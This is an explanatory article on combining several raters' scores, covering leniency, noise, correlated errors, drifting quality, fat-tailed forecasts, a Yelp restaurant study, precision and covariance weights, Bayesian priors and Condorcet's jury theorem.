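# Weighting ratings by the reliability and reputation of the raters

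## What does an average of ratings assume about the raters?

Websites, juries, grant panels and research projects often ask several people to judge the same thing and then combine their ratings into one score. Most take a simple average, which counts every rater equally. A weighted average counts some raters more than others, either because their scores are more accurate or because they have a better reputation with the site or the public.

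Suppose three people eat at the same restaurant and rate it on a review site, which shows a single number for each restaurant. Ana gives it 4 stars, Ben 3 and Carl 1. The simple average is (4 + 3 + 1) / 3, or about 2.7. If the site gives Ana 50% of the weight, Ben 30% and Carl 20%, the average is 3.1. If it swaps Ana's and Carl's weights, the average is 2.2. Which average is closest to the restaurant's true quality, if there is such a thing, depends on why the three disagree, and nobody can tell that from the ratings alone.

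### What goes into a rating

The usual model splits a rating into three parts:

$$r_{ij} = q_j + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $i$ gives to item $j$. The quality $q_j$ is the unknown value that the ratings are meant to estimate, and it is the same for every rater. The leniency $b_i$ is rater $i$'s constant tendency to score above the quality, and it is negative for a harsh rater. The noise $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. It changes unpredictably from item to item, for example because Carl had a cold or hit the wrong star. Over many items a rater's noise averages out to zero, because any constant part of it would be counted as leniency.

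*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) uses the model for panels that assess grant proposals and job applicants, and traces the approach back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed it for trials of crop treatments.

Suppose the restaurant's quality is 3. Ana's 4 could then include half a star of leniency and half a star of noise, and Carl's 1 could include a leniency of −1.5 and a noise of −0.5. The site has only the total ratings, so it needs more ratings from the same people to separate leniency from noise. If Carl scores about a star and a half below everyone else wherever he eats, his leniency is about −1.5.

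However many ratings there are, they can't separate the overall quality of the restaurants from the overall leniency of the raters. If every restaurant were one star better and every rater one star less lenient, the ratings would be the same. MacKay and colleagues therefore require the leniencies to add up to zero, so a rater's leniency is measured relative to the other raters. This doesn't affect the ranking of the restaurants, but no one can tell from these ratings whether the raters as a group are too generous.

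Raters also differ in how noisy they are. The standard measure is the variance $\sigma_i^2$, the average of the squared noise, and precision is one divided by the variance. A rater whose noise has a standard deviation of half a star has a precision of 4, and one whose noise has a standard deviation of a full star has a precision of 1. If the noise is bell-shaped, about two thirds of the first rater's scores land within half a star of what they would be without noise. *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2012), which models restaurant reviews on Yelp, assumes that a reviewer is equally precise at every restaurant. MacKay and colleagues let precision vary from item to item, since a grant assessor may know one field well and another hardly at all.

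### Steep raters and flat raters

In the model so far, everybody's ratings go up by one star when the quality goes up by one star. Plenty of people don't rate like that. Some give 4 stars to nearly everything. A slope $a_i$ for each rater takes care of this:

$$r_{ij} = a_i q_j + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Without noise, a rater with a slope of 1 and no leniency gives 2 stars to a restaurant of quality 2 and 5 stars to one of quality 5. A rater with a slope of 0.1 and a $b_i$ of 3.5 gives them 3.7 and 4.0, which both round to 4 stars. The second rater is lenient toward the bad restaurant and harsh toward the good one, so a single number no longer describes their leniency, and $b_i$ is just the level their scores start from.

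*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) fits a version of this for scales with a few ordered categories, using language models as the raters. Ratings "rise sharply" with quality when the slope is large and "barely depend on it" when the slope is near zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) adds the same kind of slope to the model behind Community Notes, the program on the social network X in which users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes.

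A rater with a low slope can still be a good rater. If someone rates every restaurant between 3.0 and 3.5, but always in the right order and at the right relative distances, stretching their scale recovers everything they know. Stretching the scale also stretches the noise, however. Subtracting $b_i$ and dividing by $a_i$ leaves the quality plus $e_{ij}/a_i$, so at a slope of 0.5, half a star of noise becomes a full star.

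Even that depends on where the noise enters. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, suppose that a reviewer first forms a noisy impression of a paper and then translates the impression into a score. A low slope in that translation shrinks the noise along with the quality, so the score loses no information unless the slope is zero.

So reliability, meaning how closely a rater's scores follow quality after correcting for leniency, depends on slope and noise together. A lenient rater can still be reliable, just as a kitchen scale that always reads 500 grams too heavy still works for anyone who knows to subtract 500 grams.

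### The two averages

With $n$ raters for item $j$, the simple average is

$$\bar{r}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ij}$$

The sign $\sum$ means "add up over all the raters from 1 to $n$". The weighted average is

$$\hat{r}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_{ij}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

The weight $w_i$ is rater $i$'s share of the influence. A site that keeps its weights as points, say 5, 3 and 2, divides each by the total of 10 to get the shares. The simple average is the case where every $w_i$ equals $1/n$.

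Since no weight is negative, a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest ratings, so no choice of weights turns 4, 3 and 1 into 4.5. If all three diners are harsh, reweighting them can't correct the score, and the site has to subtract each person's leniency before averaging. Correcting for leniency and weighting by precision are separate adjustments that can be used alone or together, and a simple average uses neither.

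Putting the basic model (slope 1 for everybody) into the weighted average shows where the error comes from:

$$\hat{r}_j = q_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i b_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i e_{ij}$$

Suppose each rating is the item's quality plus the rater's leniency plus noise. If the weights add up to one, the weighted average equals the quality plus an error from leniency and an error from noise.

### When the simple average is the best summary

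Dai and colleagues state that the simple average is efficient when the ratings are i.i.d., unbiased signals of a constant true quality. Efficient means, roughly, that no other unbiased way of combining the same ratings has a smaller typical error. I.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed", which means that the raters' errors are independent of one another and come from the same distribution. Together, these conditions make five assumptions.

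1. The raters have equal precision. If they do, and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined noise is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$. Shares that add up to one have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. For three raters that sum is 0.33, against 0.38 for the 50/30/20 split, so favoring Ana would only make the score noisier. Once precisions differ this argument is gone, and some set of unequal weights does better. (In the model with slopes, the slopes have to be equal too.)

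2. Leniency cancels out. For each item, the generous raters and the harsh ones balance. If the site only wants a ranking, it is enough that the leftover is the same for every item, and that happens automatically when the same people rate everything, since each restaurant then gets the same bonus or penalty. On review sites and in academic peer review, different people rate different items, and a paper can do badly because it drew two strict reviewers.

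3. Errors are independent. Knowing that Ben scored too high gives no hint about Carl. Under this assumption $n$ raters cut the variance of the noise to $\sigma^2/n$, so four raters halve its typical size and a hundred cut it to a tenth. People who read the earlier reviews before scoring, or who all came on the night the oven broke, have an error in common, and adding more of them doesn't remove it.

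4. The quality doesn't change. Restaurants get new chefs. A two-year-old rating may have been exactly right about a kitchen that no longer exists, yet in a simple average it counts as much as one from last week.

5. There is a single quality, and every rater is trying to report it. If Ana scores the food and Carl scores the service, then their average is an answer to a question that neither of them had in mind. The same goes for a rival owner who leaves 1 star out of spite. On Community Notes the trouble is politics, and the model there has an extra term, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the slant of the note, to soak up ratings that people give out of loyalty to a side.

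Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes on yes-or-no questions, needs assumptions similar to the first, third and fifth of these, and Goyal and colleagues write that such assumptions "rarely hold in practice". The simple average can still be reasonable when they fail, because a mild violation can cause only a small error. For example, if precisions are nearly equal, the best weights are nearly equal too.

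Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, point out that a rule with access only to the votes should weigh every vote equally. Unequal weights need further information about the voters, such as how much experience each has. With only a 4, a 3 and a 1 to go on, the site has no grounds for favoring Ana over Carl. It could report the median, which stays at 3 however low Carl's rating goes, but the median also treats the raters alike, since it would still be 3 if Ana and Carl traded ratings. To justify unequal weights, the site would need other information, such as what Ana and Carl said about other restaurants.

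### Reliability and reputation

Review sites often also have signs of a rater's reputation, such as the badge next to a name, the follower count and the number of "helpful" votes. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, adopts a dictionary definition of reputation as a person's overall quality or character "as seen or judged by people in general". Reliability, by contrast, depends on how someone's scores relate to the quality of what they rate, whether or not anybody has noticed.

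A reviewer with a badge, 900 reviews and thousands of followers may write very funny reviews but give nearly every restaurant 4 stars. A newcomer with no followers may give scores that rise and fall with the quality of the food. The newcomer is the more reliable rater, but a site that weights ratings by reputation would let the funny reviewer's scores swamp the newcomer's, and its averages would all drift toward 4.

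The opposite mismatch exists too. Jøsang's example is "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which makes sense coming from someone who knows the person first-hand. Reputation is built from other people's ratings, so an average of opinions about reviewers can go wrong in the same ways as an average of restaurant ratings. Here, for instance, the followers may have been scoring the jokes. The advantage of reputation is that a site can look it up, whereas it has to estimate reliability.

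### Estimating a fact, or summing up what people like

All of this assumes that the restaurant has a quality that raters can get right or wrong. Perhaps Carl gave it 1 star because it is Sichuanese and he can't stand chili. His rating is a poor measurement of how good the cooking is, so it deserves little weight if the site wants to estimate that. But if the site wants to tell its readers how much people enjoyed eating there, his rating is accurate, and giving it less weight means counting his enjoyment less than other people's.

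Voting theory has the same divide. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views. In the first, voters' preferences are personal, and a vote should find a good compromise between them. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, and votes are noisy estimates of which ones. Pitis and Zhang call these collective compromise and collective estimation. For a compromise, they say, it is natural to require anonymity, the condition that the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. For an estimate, better-informed and more diverse opinions should count for more. They add that unequal votes raise concerns about fairness in settings such as national elections, where the estimation approach may be inappropriate.

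A summary of preferences can also use weights, to correct for who writes reviews. If lunch customers write 90% of a restaurant's reviews but are only half of its customers, a site may give their reviews less weight so that the score reflects the mix of people who eat there. This doesn't assume that dinner customers know more about food.

A restaurant's star rating usually reflects both things that are bad for everyone, such as cold soup, and matters of taste, such as chili. Economists call the part that everyone would agree on vertical quality, and the part that depends on the person horizontal preference. Dai and colleagues want to measure vertical quality, so they treat taste as part of the reviewer's strictness. If a reviewer has mostly reviewed other kinds of restaurant, their model allows for a different strictness at this one. The adjusted score then represents the rating that a reviewer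 with average characteristics would give, so somebody who hates chili as much as Carl does would still be better off reading Carl's review.

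## How does an unweighted average go wrong?

How a simple average goes wrong depends on which of its assumptions fails. Some failures only make the score noisier, and collecting more ratings fixes that. Others remain no matter how many people rate, and one gets worse as the number of ratings grows.

### Unequal noise

Three people rate the same film. None of them is lenient or harsh, and their errors are independent, but the variances of their noise are 0.25, 1 and 4. Roughly, the first misses by half a star, the second by one star and the third by two. To get the variance of the simple average, add the three variances and divide by the square of the number of raters:

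$$\frac{0.25 + 1 + 4}{3^2} \approx 0.583$$

The best rater alone has a variance of 0.25, so a site would get a more accurate score by using only that rater's rating than by averaging all three. Combining all three with suitable unequal weights would be more accurate still.

An extra rater doesn't have to be terrible to do harm. If $m$ raters have an average variance of $v$, their simple average has a variance of $v/m$. Adding someone with variance $s$ changes that to $(mv + s)/(m+1)^2$, which is an improvement only if

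$$s < \left(2 + \frac{1}{m}\right) v$$

Adding a second rater to an unweighted average helps only if their variance is less than three times the first rater's. In a large crowd, a new rater's variance must be less than about twice the crowd's average variance. In the film example, the second rater has four times the first's variance, so adding them raises the variance of the average rating from 0.25 to 0.31.

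The flaws of an unweighted average matter less when there are many raters. With a hundred raters of each type, the variance falls to 0.0058, so the typical error is less than 0.08 stars. Good weights would reach the same accuracy with fewer ratings, but someone choosing a film wouldn't notice the difference, although grant applicants might if only three assessors were rating them.

### Leniency

Suppose film A has a quality of 3 stars, and everyone who rates it is one star too generous. Film B has a quality of 4 stars, and everyone who rates it is one star too harsh. The unweighted average gives film A 4 stars and film B 3, so the worse film ranks first. Another thousand ratings from the same kinds of people would not correct the order, but would make it look more certain.

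Weights can't correct this leniency, just as they couldn't correct for the three harsh diners. To subtract it, the site has to know how these people rate films that others have also rated.

The example is extreme, but a worse film ranks above a better one whenever its raters are more lenient by more than the difference in quality, and a moderate difference in leniency can arise just from who watches what. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* (2025) looks for such differences in ratings from two film sites, IMDb and MovieLens, and measures users' experience by the number of ratings they have posted. Experienced users choose better films, as measured by outside indicators such as Academy Awards and nominations. They also rate more harshly than novices on more than 98% of films. Good films therefore attract harsher raters, which brings their averages closer to those of mediocre films.

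Suppose experienced users rate the same film half a star lower than other users do, and make up 80% of the raters of one film and 20% of the raters of another. Their harsher ratings lower the first film's unweighted average by 0.4 stars and the second's by 0.1. If the first film is better by less than 0.3 stars, it will rank below the second.

The study corrects for this with a fixed-point algorithm, which repeats the correction until the scores stop changing. The corrected scores reverse the order of the two films in more than 8% of comparisons, and they agree better with the outside measures of quality. That agreement is decent evidence that the correction improves the scores, though Academy Award voters are very experienced viewers themselves and may share the tastes of experienced users. No one is cheating here, and Bondi and Rossi (2025) argue that such biases come from the design of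 feedback systems as well as from fake reviews.

### Shared error

Diners who all came on the night the oven broke can't average that error away, but most raters share only part of their error. For raters who are equally noisy, one formula covers everything between complete independence and complete agreement. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single rater's error and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two raters, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. Then the simple average of $m$ raters has the variance

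$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

Each rater's error can be split into a part that all raters share, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a private part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging $m$ ratings divides the variance of the private part by $m$ and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the error variance of the average is $\rho\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\sigma^2/m$.

The average of $m$ independent ratings has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, so the average of $m$ correlated ratings is only as precise as that of $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to about 2.7 independent raters and a hundred to about 3.3, and the equivalent number can never exceed $1/\rho$, or 3.33. Even at a correlation of 0.05, a thousand raters are equivalent to only about 20 independent ones.

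Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. They found that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly.

Many AI developers use panels of language models to grade the output of other models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on a thousand pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

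The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the thousand pairs, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Kohli estimates that only 6.8% of the gap arises because some pairs are harder than others (13.5% with a finer grading of difficulty). The methods Kohli tried for weighting the models by their accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the right answers.

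People share errors too, though perhaps fewer than the models do. Kohli's figures for human annotators on three sets of questions were 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

Raters who share an error look trustworthy because they agree. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time.

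Averaging correlated raters can still help. In the formula, the variance of the average is never higher than that of a single rater, as long as the raters are equally noisy. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, used 21 configurations of AI judges that were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than every one of its members. On another set of questions, Kohli's panel scored 77.7%, while its best member scored 84.2%. This can happen when one member is much better than the rest and the others make the same mistakes, so the mistakes don't cancel out.

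### Changing quality

Dai and colleagues imagine two restaurants. One gets 2-star ratings for a year and then 4-star ratings for a year, and the other gets the same ratings in the opposite order. If each year has equally many ratings, both restaurants average 3 stars. For somebody deciding where to eat tonight, that is a star too low for the restaurant that improved and a star too high for the one that declined.

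A simple average responds more slowly to changes in quality as ratings accumulate, because the latest of $N$ ratings has a weight of only $1/N$. Suppose a restaurant has 40 ratings averaging 3 when a new chef raises its quality to 4. Ten accurate new ratings bring the average to 3.2, and it takes 40 to reach 3.5. A restaurant with 400 old ratings would need 400 new ones to reach 3.5, so the most popular restaurants have the most outdated scores. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, the error of the simple average keeps growing with the number of reviews when quality drifts, and in one case it reaches a full star after 60 reviews.

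### Extreme errors

A rating on a one-to-five-star scale can't be more than four stars off. But when people estimate an open-ended number, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, a single error can dominate the average. If five experts estimate 9, 10, 11, 12 and 1,000, the simple average is about 208, which is far from every estimate, while the median is 11.

More experts normally dilute an error like that. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that for real expert forecasts they may not, because the errors are too fat-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. To illustrate the idea, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and inverts them, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000. The running average of the original numbers soon settles near one half. The running average of the inverted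 numbers never settles, because every so often a number arrives that is large enough to lift the average of all the earlier ones. (Inverted numbers are an extreme case, since their theoretical mean is infinite. Plenty of fat-tailed distributions have a finite mean, and their averages do settle eventually, although it can take a very long time.)

Cooke's 2025 data come from 40 panels in which 698 experts made 10,189 forecasts of quantities that later became known. Cooke averaged the experts' forecasts for each question and measured the error as the distance between forecast and truth, divided by the truth. The running average of these errors kept growing as more questions were included, even without the questions whose true value was below 0.1, where dividing by a tiny number inflates the error. Over all the questions, the mean error was about 23,000 times the true value. Using only the expert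 in each panel whose stated probabilities best matched the outcomes gave a mean error of 6.3 times the true value.

The figure of 23,000 is less informative than it looks because a single question, on which the averaged forecast was wrong by eight orders of magnitude, could account for most of it. The running averages also pool errors from very different questions, whereas a site or a panel averages several people's answers to the same question. Cooke writes that the panels are too small to examine the tails of each one separately. The 2025 data give some support to the 2026 paper's claim that adding experts makes averaged forecasts worse. Larger panels had somewhat larger errors, but the correlation was weak and those panels were answering different questions.

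*Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, a larger study, finds milder tails. Across 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts, large disagreements with the consensus are clearly more common than a bell curve allows. Most of the data sets lie somewhere between a bell curve and a double-exponential distribution, in which errors of more than three standard deviations are about five times as common as under a bell curve. With tails like these, the simple average still settles as more estimates are added, but it is inefficient. If the errors are double-exponential, the median of a large group has half the variance of the mean. The study proposes averaging the mean and the median.

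Both findings can be true, because one is about distance from the consensus and the other is about distance from the truth. The members of a panel can be close to one another even if they are all wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Cooke proposes asking each expert for a probability distribution instead of averaging single numbers, with or without weights. Combining the distributions limits the influence of one wild estimate, and adding experts then improves the result.

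### Four thousand restaurants on Yelp

Only Dai and colleagues measure several of these failures at once on a real review site. They use the 134,730 reviews, written by 18,778 reviewers, that Yelp displayed for 4,101 Seattle restaurants in February 2010.

In their model, a diner comes away with an impression, which is the restaurant's current quality plus noise. The diner's rating is

$$\text{rating} = \text{leniency} + (1-k)\times\text{impression} + k\times\text{best guess}$$

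The best guess combines the diner's own impression with everything the earlier reviews imply about the restaurant. If $k$ is positive, the diner conforms to earlier reviewers, and if it is negative, the diner exaggerates the difference. Leniency varies with the diner's reviewing history and with how long the restaurant has been on Yelp. Quality takes a small random step each quarter. We can use review dates to tell these steps from noise, because if quality drifts, reviews written a year apart should differ more than reviews written a week apart.

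The adjusted score is a running estimate that moves part of the way toward each new rating, after correcting that rating for leniency. It moves further if the old estimate has become uncertain with time. With the study's figures and one review a month, a new review has a weight of roughly 8%, no matter how many came before, compared with 1% in a simple average of 100 reviews.

Yelp gives an "elite" badge to people who write many good reviews. The 1,788 elite reviewers wrote about a third of the reviews and were slightly more precise than the others. At restaurants without a specific foreign cuisine, the standard deviation of their noise was 0.90 stars, against 0.98 for everyone else, so an elite review is worth about 1.2 ordinary ones. With that mix of reviewers, even the best weights for precision would reduce the variance of the average by less than 1%. Dai and colleagues don't expect large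 gains from weighting for precision either. They also don't expect much from correcting for conformity, since $k$ is about 0.01 for elite reviewers and −0.12 for the rest.

Changes in quality over time matter more. The change from one quarter to the next has a standard deviation of about 0.13 stars. The paper multiplies this by four to get about half a star a year, but independent changes partly cancel out, so the yearly standard deviation is about a quarter of a star.

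Ratings also tend to fall as a restaurant gets older. After allowing for drift, the model puts a review written six years after a restaurant's first one 0.38 stars below a review written after a year and a half. Either later reviewers are harsher or restaurants really do get worse, and star ratings can't settle which. Dai and colleagues calculate the adjusted score both ways and compare it with the simple average at the last review of each of the 3,345 restaurants that had at least three:

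| Reason for the falling ratings | Gap over 0.15 stars | Gap over 0.25 stars | More common error of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later reviewers are harsher | 41.38% | 19.10% | Too low |
| Restaurants get worse | 18.95% | 5.33% | Too high |

The gap between the two scores grows as a restaurant ages. Depending on the reason for the trend, the scores differ by more than 0.15 stars for 10% or 4% of reviews in the first two years, and for 73% or 30% after four years. The researchers believe that both reasons apply, which would put the true shares somewhere in between.

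Averaging only recent reviews did worse than averaging all of them. If later reviewers are harsher, the average of the last six months was more than 0.15 stars from the adjusted score for 55% of reviews, compared with 34% for the simple average. The median restaurant gets about one review a month, so a six-month window discards most of the information. The adjusted score also favors recent reviews, which has a drawback. In a simulation, one extremely low rating lowered the adjusted score more than the simple average, although the adjusted score also recovered sooner.

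All these gaps are differences between two estimates. Nobody observed the true quality of any restaurant, so the study can't establish that the adjusted score is closer to it. The adjusted score is more accurate in simulations, but Dai and colleagues generated the simulated ratings from their own model, which nearly guarantees that result. They also had no data on people who never went to a restaurant, or who went and didn't write a review. If people mostly eat where they expect to like the food, the ratings are too high, and neither score corrects for that. Most of the gap comes from drift and from the trend with age, so the study gives good support for discounting a five-year-old review but only weak support for giving some reviewers more weight than others.

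In February 2016 the same researchers also asked 239 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, how they use restaurant reviews. They found that 93.7% look at the average rating, 56.9% at the number of reviews and 34.7% at changes in the rating over time. So most people see little besides the average, whose weaknesses the study describes. When they do read reviews, 86.6% give more weight to recent ones, which fits the adjusted score. Dai and colleagues take the answers as support for favoring more experienced reviewers too, but 69.9% of respondents ignore how complete a reviewer's profile is, and a reviewer with a complete profile isn't necessarily precise.

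## Which weights are best if each rater's reliability is known?

If a site knows how lenient and how noisy each rater is, it can subtract each rater's leniency and then choose the weights that minimize the noise in the combined score. Real sites have to estimate leniency and noise, which reduces the gain, so the calculation with known values shows the most that weighting can achieve.

### Precision weights

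Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have the three noise variances from the film example, 0.25, 1 and 4 respectively. If their errors are independent, the variance of the weighted average is $\sum w_i^2\sigma_i^2$.

To find the weights that make this as small as possible, move a tiny share of weight, $\varepsilon$, from Ben to Ana. Ana's term grows by about $2\varepsilon w_A\sigma_A^2$, and Ben's shrinks by about $2\varepsilon w_B\sigma_B^2$. As long as Ben's term shrinks by more than Ana's grows, the site should keep moving weight. It should stop when the two changes are equal. The same goes for every pair of raters, so at the minimum $w_i\sigma_i^2$ is the same for everyone, and each weight is proportional to the rater's precision:

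$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

The precisions are 4, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 5.25, so Ana gets a weight of 0.762, Ben 0.190 and Carl 0.048. The weighted average has a variance of 1/5.25 = 0.190, compared with 0.25 for Ana alone and 0.583 for the simple average. If Ana gives a film 4 stars, Ben 3 and Carl 1, the weighted average is 3.67 and the simple average is 2.67.

Carl hardly matters here. Without him the variance would rise only to 0.200. But with precision weights, every independent rater adds some precision, whereas adding a noisy rater to a simple average can make the score worse.

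Physicists use the same method to combine measurements from different experiments. They call it the best linear unbiased estimate, or BLUE, and *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) traces it back to the 1930s. The estimate is "linear" because it is a weighted average, and no other unbiased weighted average has a smaller variance, whatever the shape of the noise. With fat-tailed noise, though, a weighted median can be more accurate.

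The variances have to come from somewhere other than the ratings themselves. Lista's example is a pair of random counts. Suppose two people count the cars passing a spot on two similar days and get 80 and 120. The variance of such a count is about equal to its expected value. Using 80 and 120 as the variances gives the lower count 60% of the weight and a combined estimate of 96, although the best estimate is 100. The estimate is too low because a count that is low by chance gets extra weight. Lista recalculates the variances from the combined estimate and repeats. Here both variances become 96, so the weights become equal and the estimate becomes 100.

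### When raters share errors

Precision weights ignore any overlap between the raters' errors. To include it, the site needs the covariance of every pair of raters, which is the correlation of their errors multiplied by both standard deviations. Put the variances on the diagonal of a square table $\Sigma$ and the covariances everywhere else. The best weights are then

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

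where $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the table (the matrix counterpart of one divided by a number) and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The bottom of the fraction only makes the weights add up to one. As *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) points out, weighting by the inverse of each rater's error uses only the diagonal.

For two raters the formula is short. Ben's weight is

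$$w_B = \frac{\sigma_A^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

and Ana gets the rest. With Ana's variance at 0.25 and Ben's at 1, the correlation $\rho$ changes the weights like this:

| Correlation of errors | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.234 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
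| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.200 |

We would get a correlation of 0.5 if Ben never watched the film, but copied Ana's rating and added random slips with a variance of 0.75. His rating would then add nothing to Ana's except the slips, so he gets no weight. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang give the same explanation for forecasters with zero weight in *Too similar to combine?* (2023).

Ben's weight turns negative when the correlation between his and Ana's errors is above 0.5, which is her standard deviation divided by his. At a correlation of 1, for example, Ben's error is always exactly twice Ana's. If Ana gives a film 4 stars and Ben gives it 5, the one-star difference must equal Ana's error, so the film's quality is 3. The weights are 2 for Ana and −1 for Ben, which gives 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. This score lies outside the range of the two ratings, so no weighted average with positive weights could produce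 it. Radchenko and colleagues explain that, in general, negative weights mean both raters have probably missed in the same direction, and the gap between them indicates how far to correct.

A rater with a negative weight lowers a film's score by praising it, which few sites would want. Negative weights can also make the score worse if the correlation is estimated wrongly. If the site believes the correlation is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, its score has a variance of 0.333, and Ana's rating alone would have been better. Forecasters therefore usually set negative weights to zero or forbid them. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), forbidding them is equivalent to using the original formula with smaller variances and covariances for the raters concerned.

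Shared errors matter in larger groups too. If Ana, Ben and Carl are equally noisy, but Ben and Carl always make the same error, Ana should get half of the weight and the other two a quarter each. Precision weights would give each of the three a third, as if Carl's rating were independent of Ben's.

But no weights can remove an error that everyone shares equally, like the one from the broken oven. If all the raters are equally noisy and every pair has the same correlation, the best weighted average is the simple average.

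### Scores based on few ratings

A film whose only two ratings are both 5 stars is more likely to be a decent film with lucky ratings than a perfect one, because few films are that good. A site can allow for this with a prior, meaning what is known about films in general before anyone has rated this one.

Suppose the quality of films follows a bell curve around a general average $C$, with a precision of $m$, and the raters' combined score $I$ has a precision of $V$. *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) derives the best estimate from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

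$$\frac{V I + m C}{V + m}$$

This is precision weighting again, with the general average counted as an extra rating of precision $m$ for every film.

If films average 3 stars and their quality has a standard deviation of half a star, $m$ is 4. The score of 3.67 from Ana, Ben and Carl, with a precision of 5.25, becomes 3.38. If the film's only rating is Carl's 1 star, the estimate is 2.88, close to the average because his rating is very imprecise. If the only rating is Ana's 4 stars, it is 3.5. When a film has few ratings, its estimate therefore depends on how reliable the raters are as well as how many there are.

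When every rating has a variance of 1, this prior has the same effect as four 3-star ratings. The film with two 5-star ratings gets (10 + 12) / 6, or 3.67, while a film with 200 ratings averaging 4.5 gets 4.47. IMDb originally ranked its Top 250 with a formula of this kind, using the number of votes in place of $V$.

The drawback is that the estimate is now biased. Over all films it has a smaller average squared error than the raters' score alone, but an excellent new film is scored too low at first. With a prior worth four ratings, a film that gets only 5-star ratings needs 12 of them to reach 4.5. *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design* (2022) therefore treats the strength of the prior as a design choice for the platform, with a strength of zero giving the simple average.

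### Condorcet's jury theorem

Sometimes raters answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a review is fake, instead of giving stars. Competence, the probability that a rater answers correctly, then replaces precision as the measure of reliability.

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem. There are two possible answers, one of them correct, and both are equally likely beforehand. The voters decide independently, all have the same competence $p$, and the simple majority wins. With an odd number $N$ of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

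$$P_N = \sum_{h=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{h} p^h (1-p)^{N-h}$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half of the voters are right. If $p$ is above one half, $P_N$ rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. Voters who are right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and about 98% in a group of 101. If $p$ is below one half, $P_N$ falls toward 0, so a larger group is worse. At exactly one half, the size of the group makes no difference.

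In large groups, this works even if voters aren't equally competent, as long as their average competence is above one half. That condition may not be enough in small groups. Grofman and colleagues give the example of one voter who is always right and two who are each right 28% of the time. Their average competence is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two poor voters often outvote the perfect one.

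### Log-odds weights

When a site knows that some raters are more reliable than others, a majority vote doesn't use that information. Bayes' rule gives the weight each vote should have.

Start with even odds between yes and no, and suppose a rater with competence $p_i$ votes yes. The probability of that vote is $p_i$ if the right answer is yes and $1-p_i$ if it is no. The vote therefore multiplies the odds in favor of yes by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. A no from the same rater divides the odds by that number. If the raters are independent, we can multiply the odds for one vote after another, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With $x_i = +1$ for a yes and $x_i = -1$ for a no, the log-odds of yes after all the votes are

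$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Choosing yes when the sum is positive and no otherwise gives the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often.

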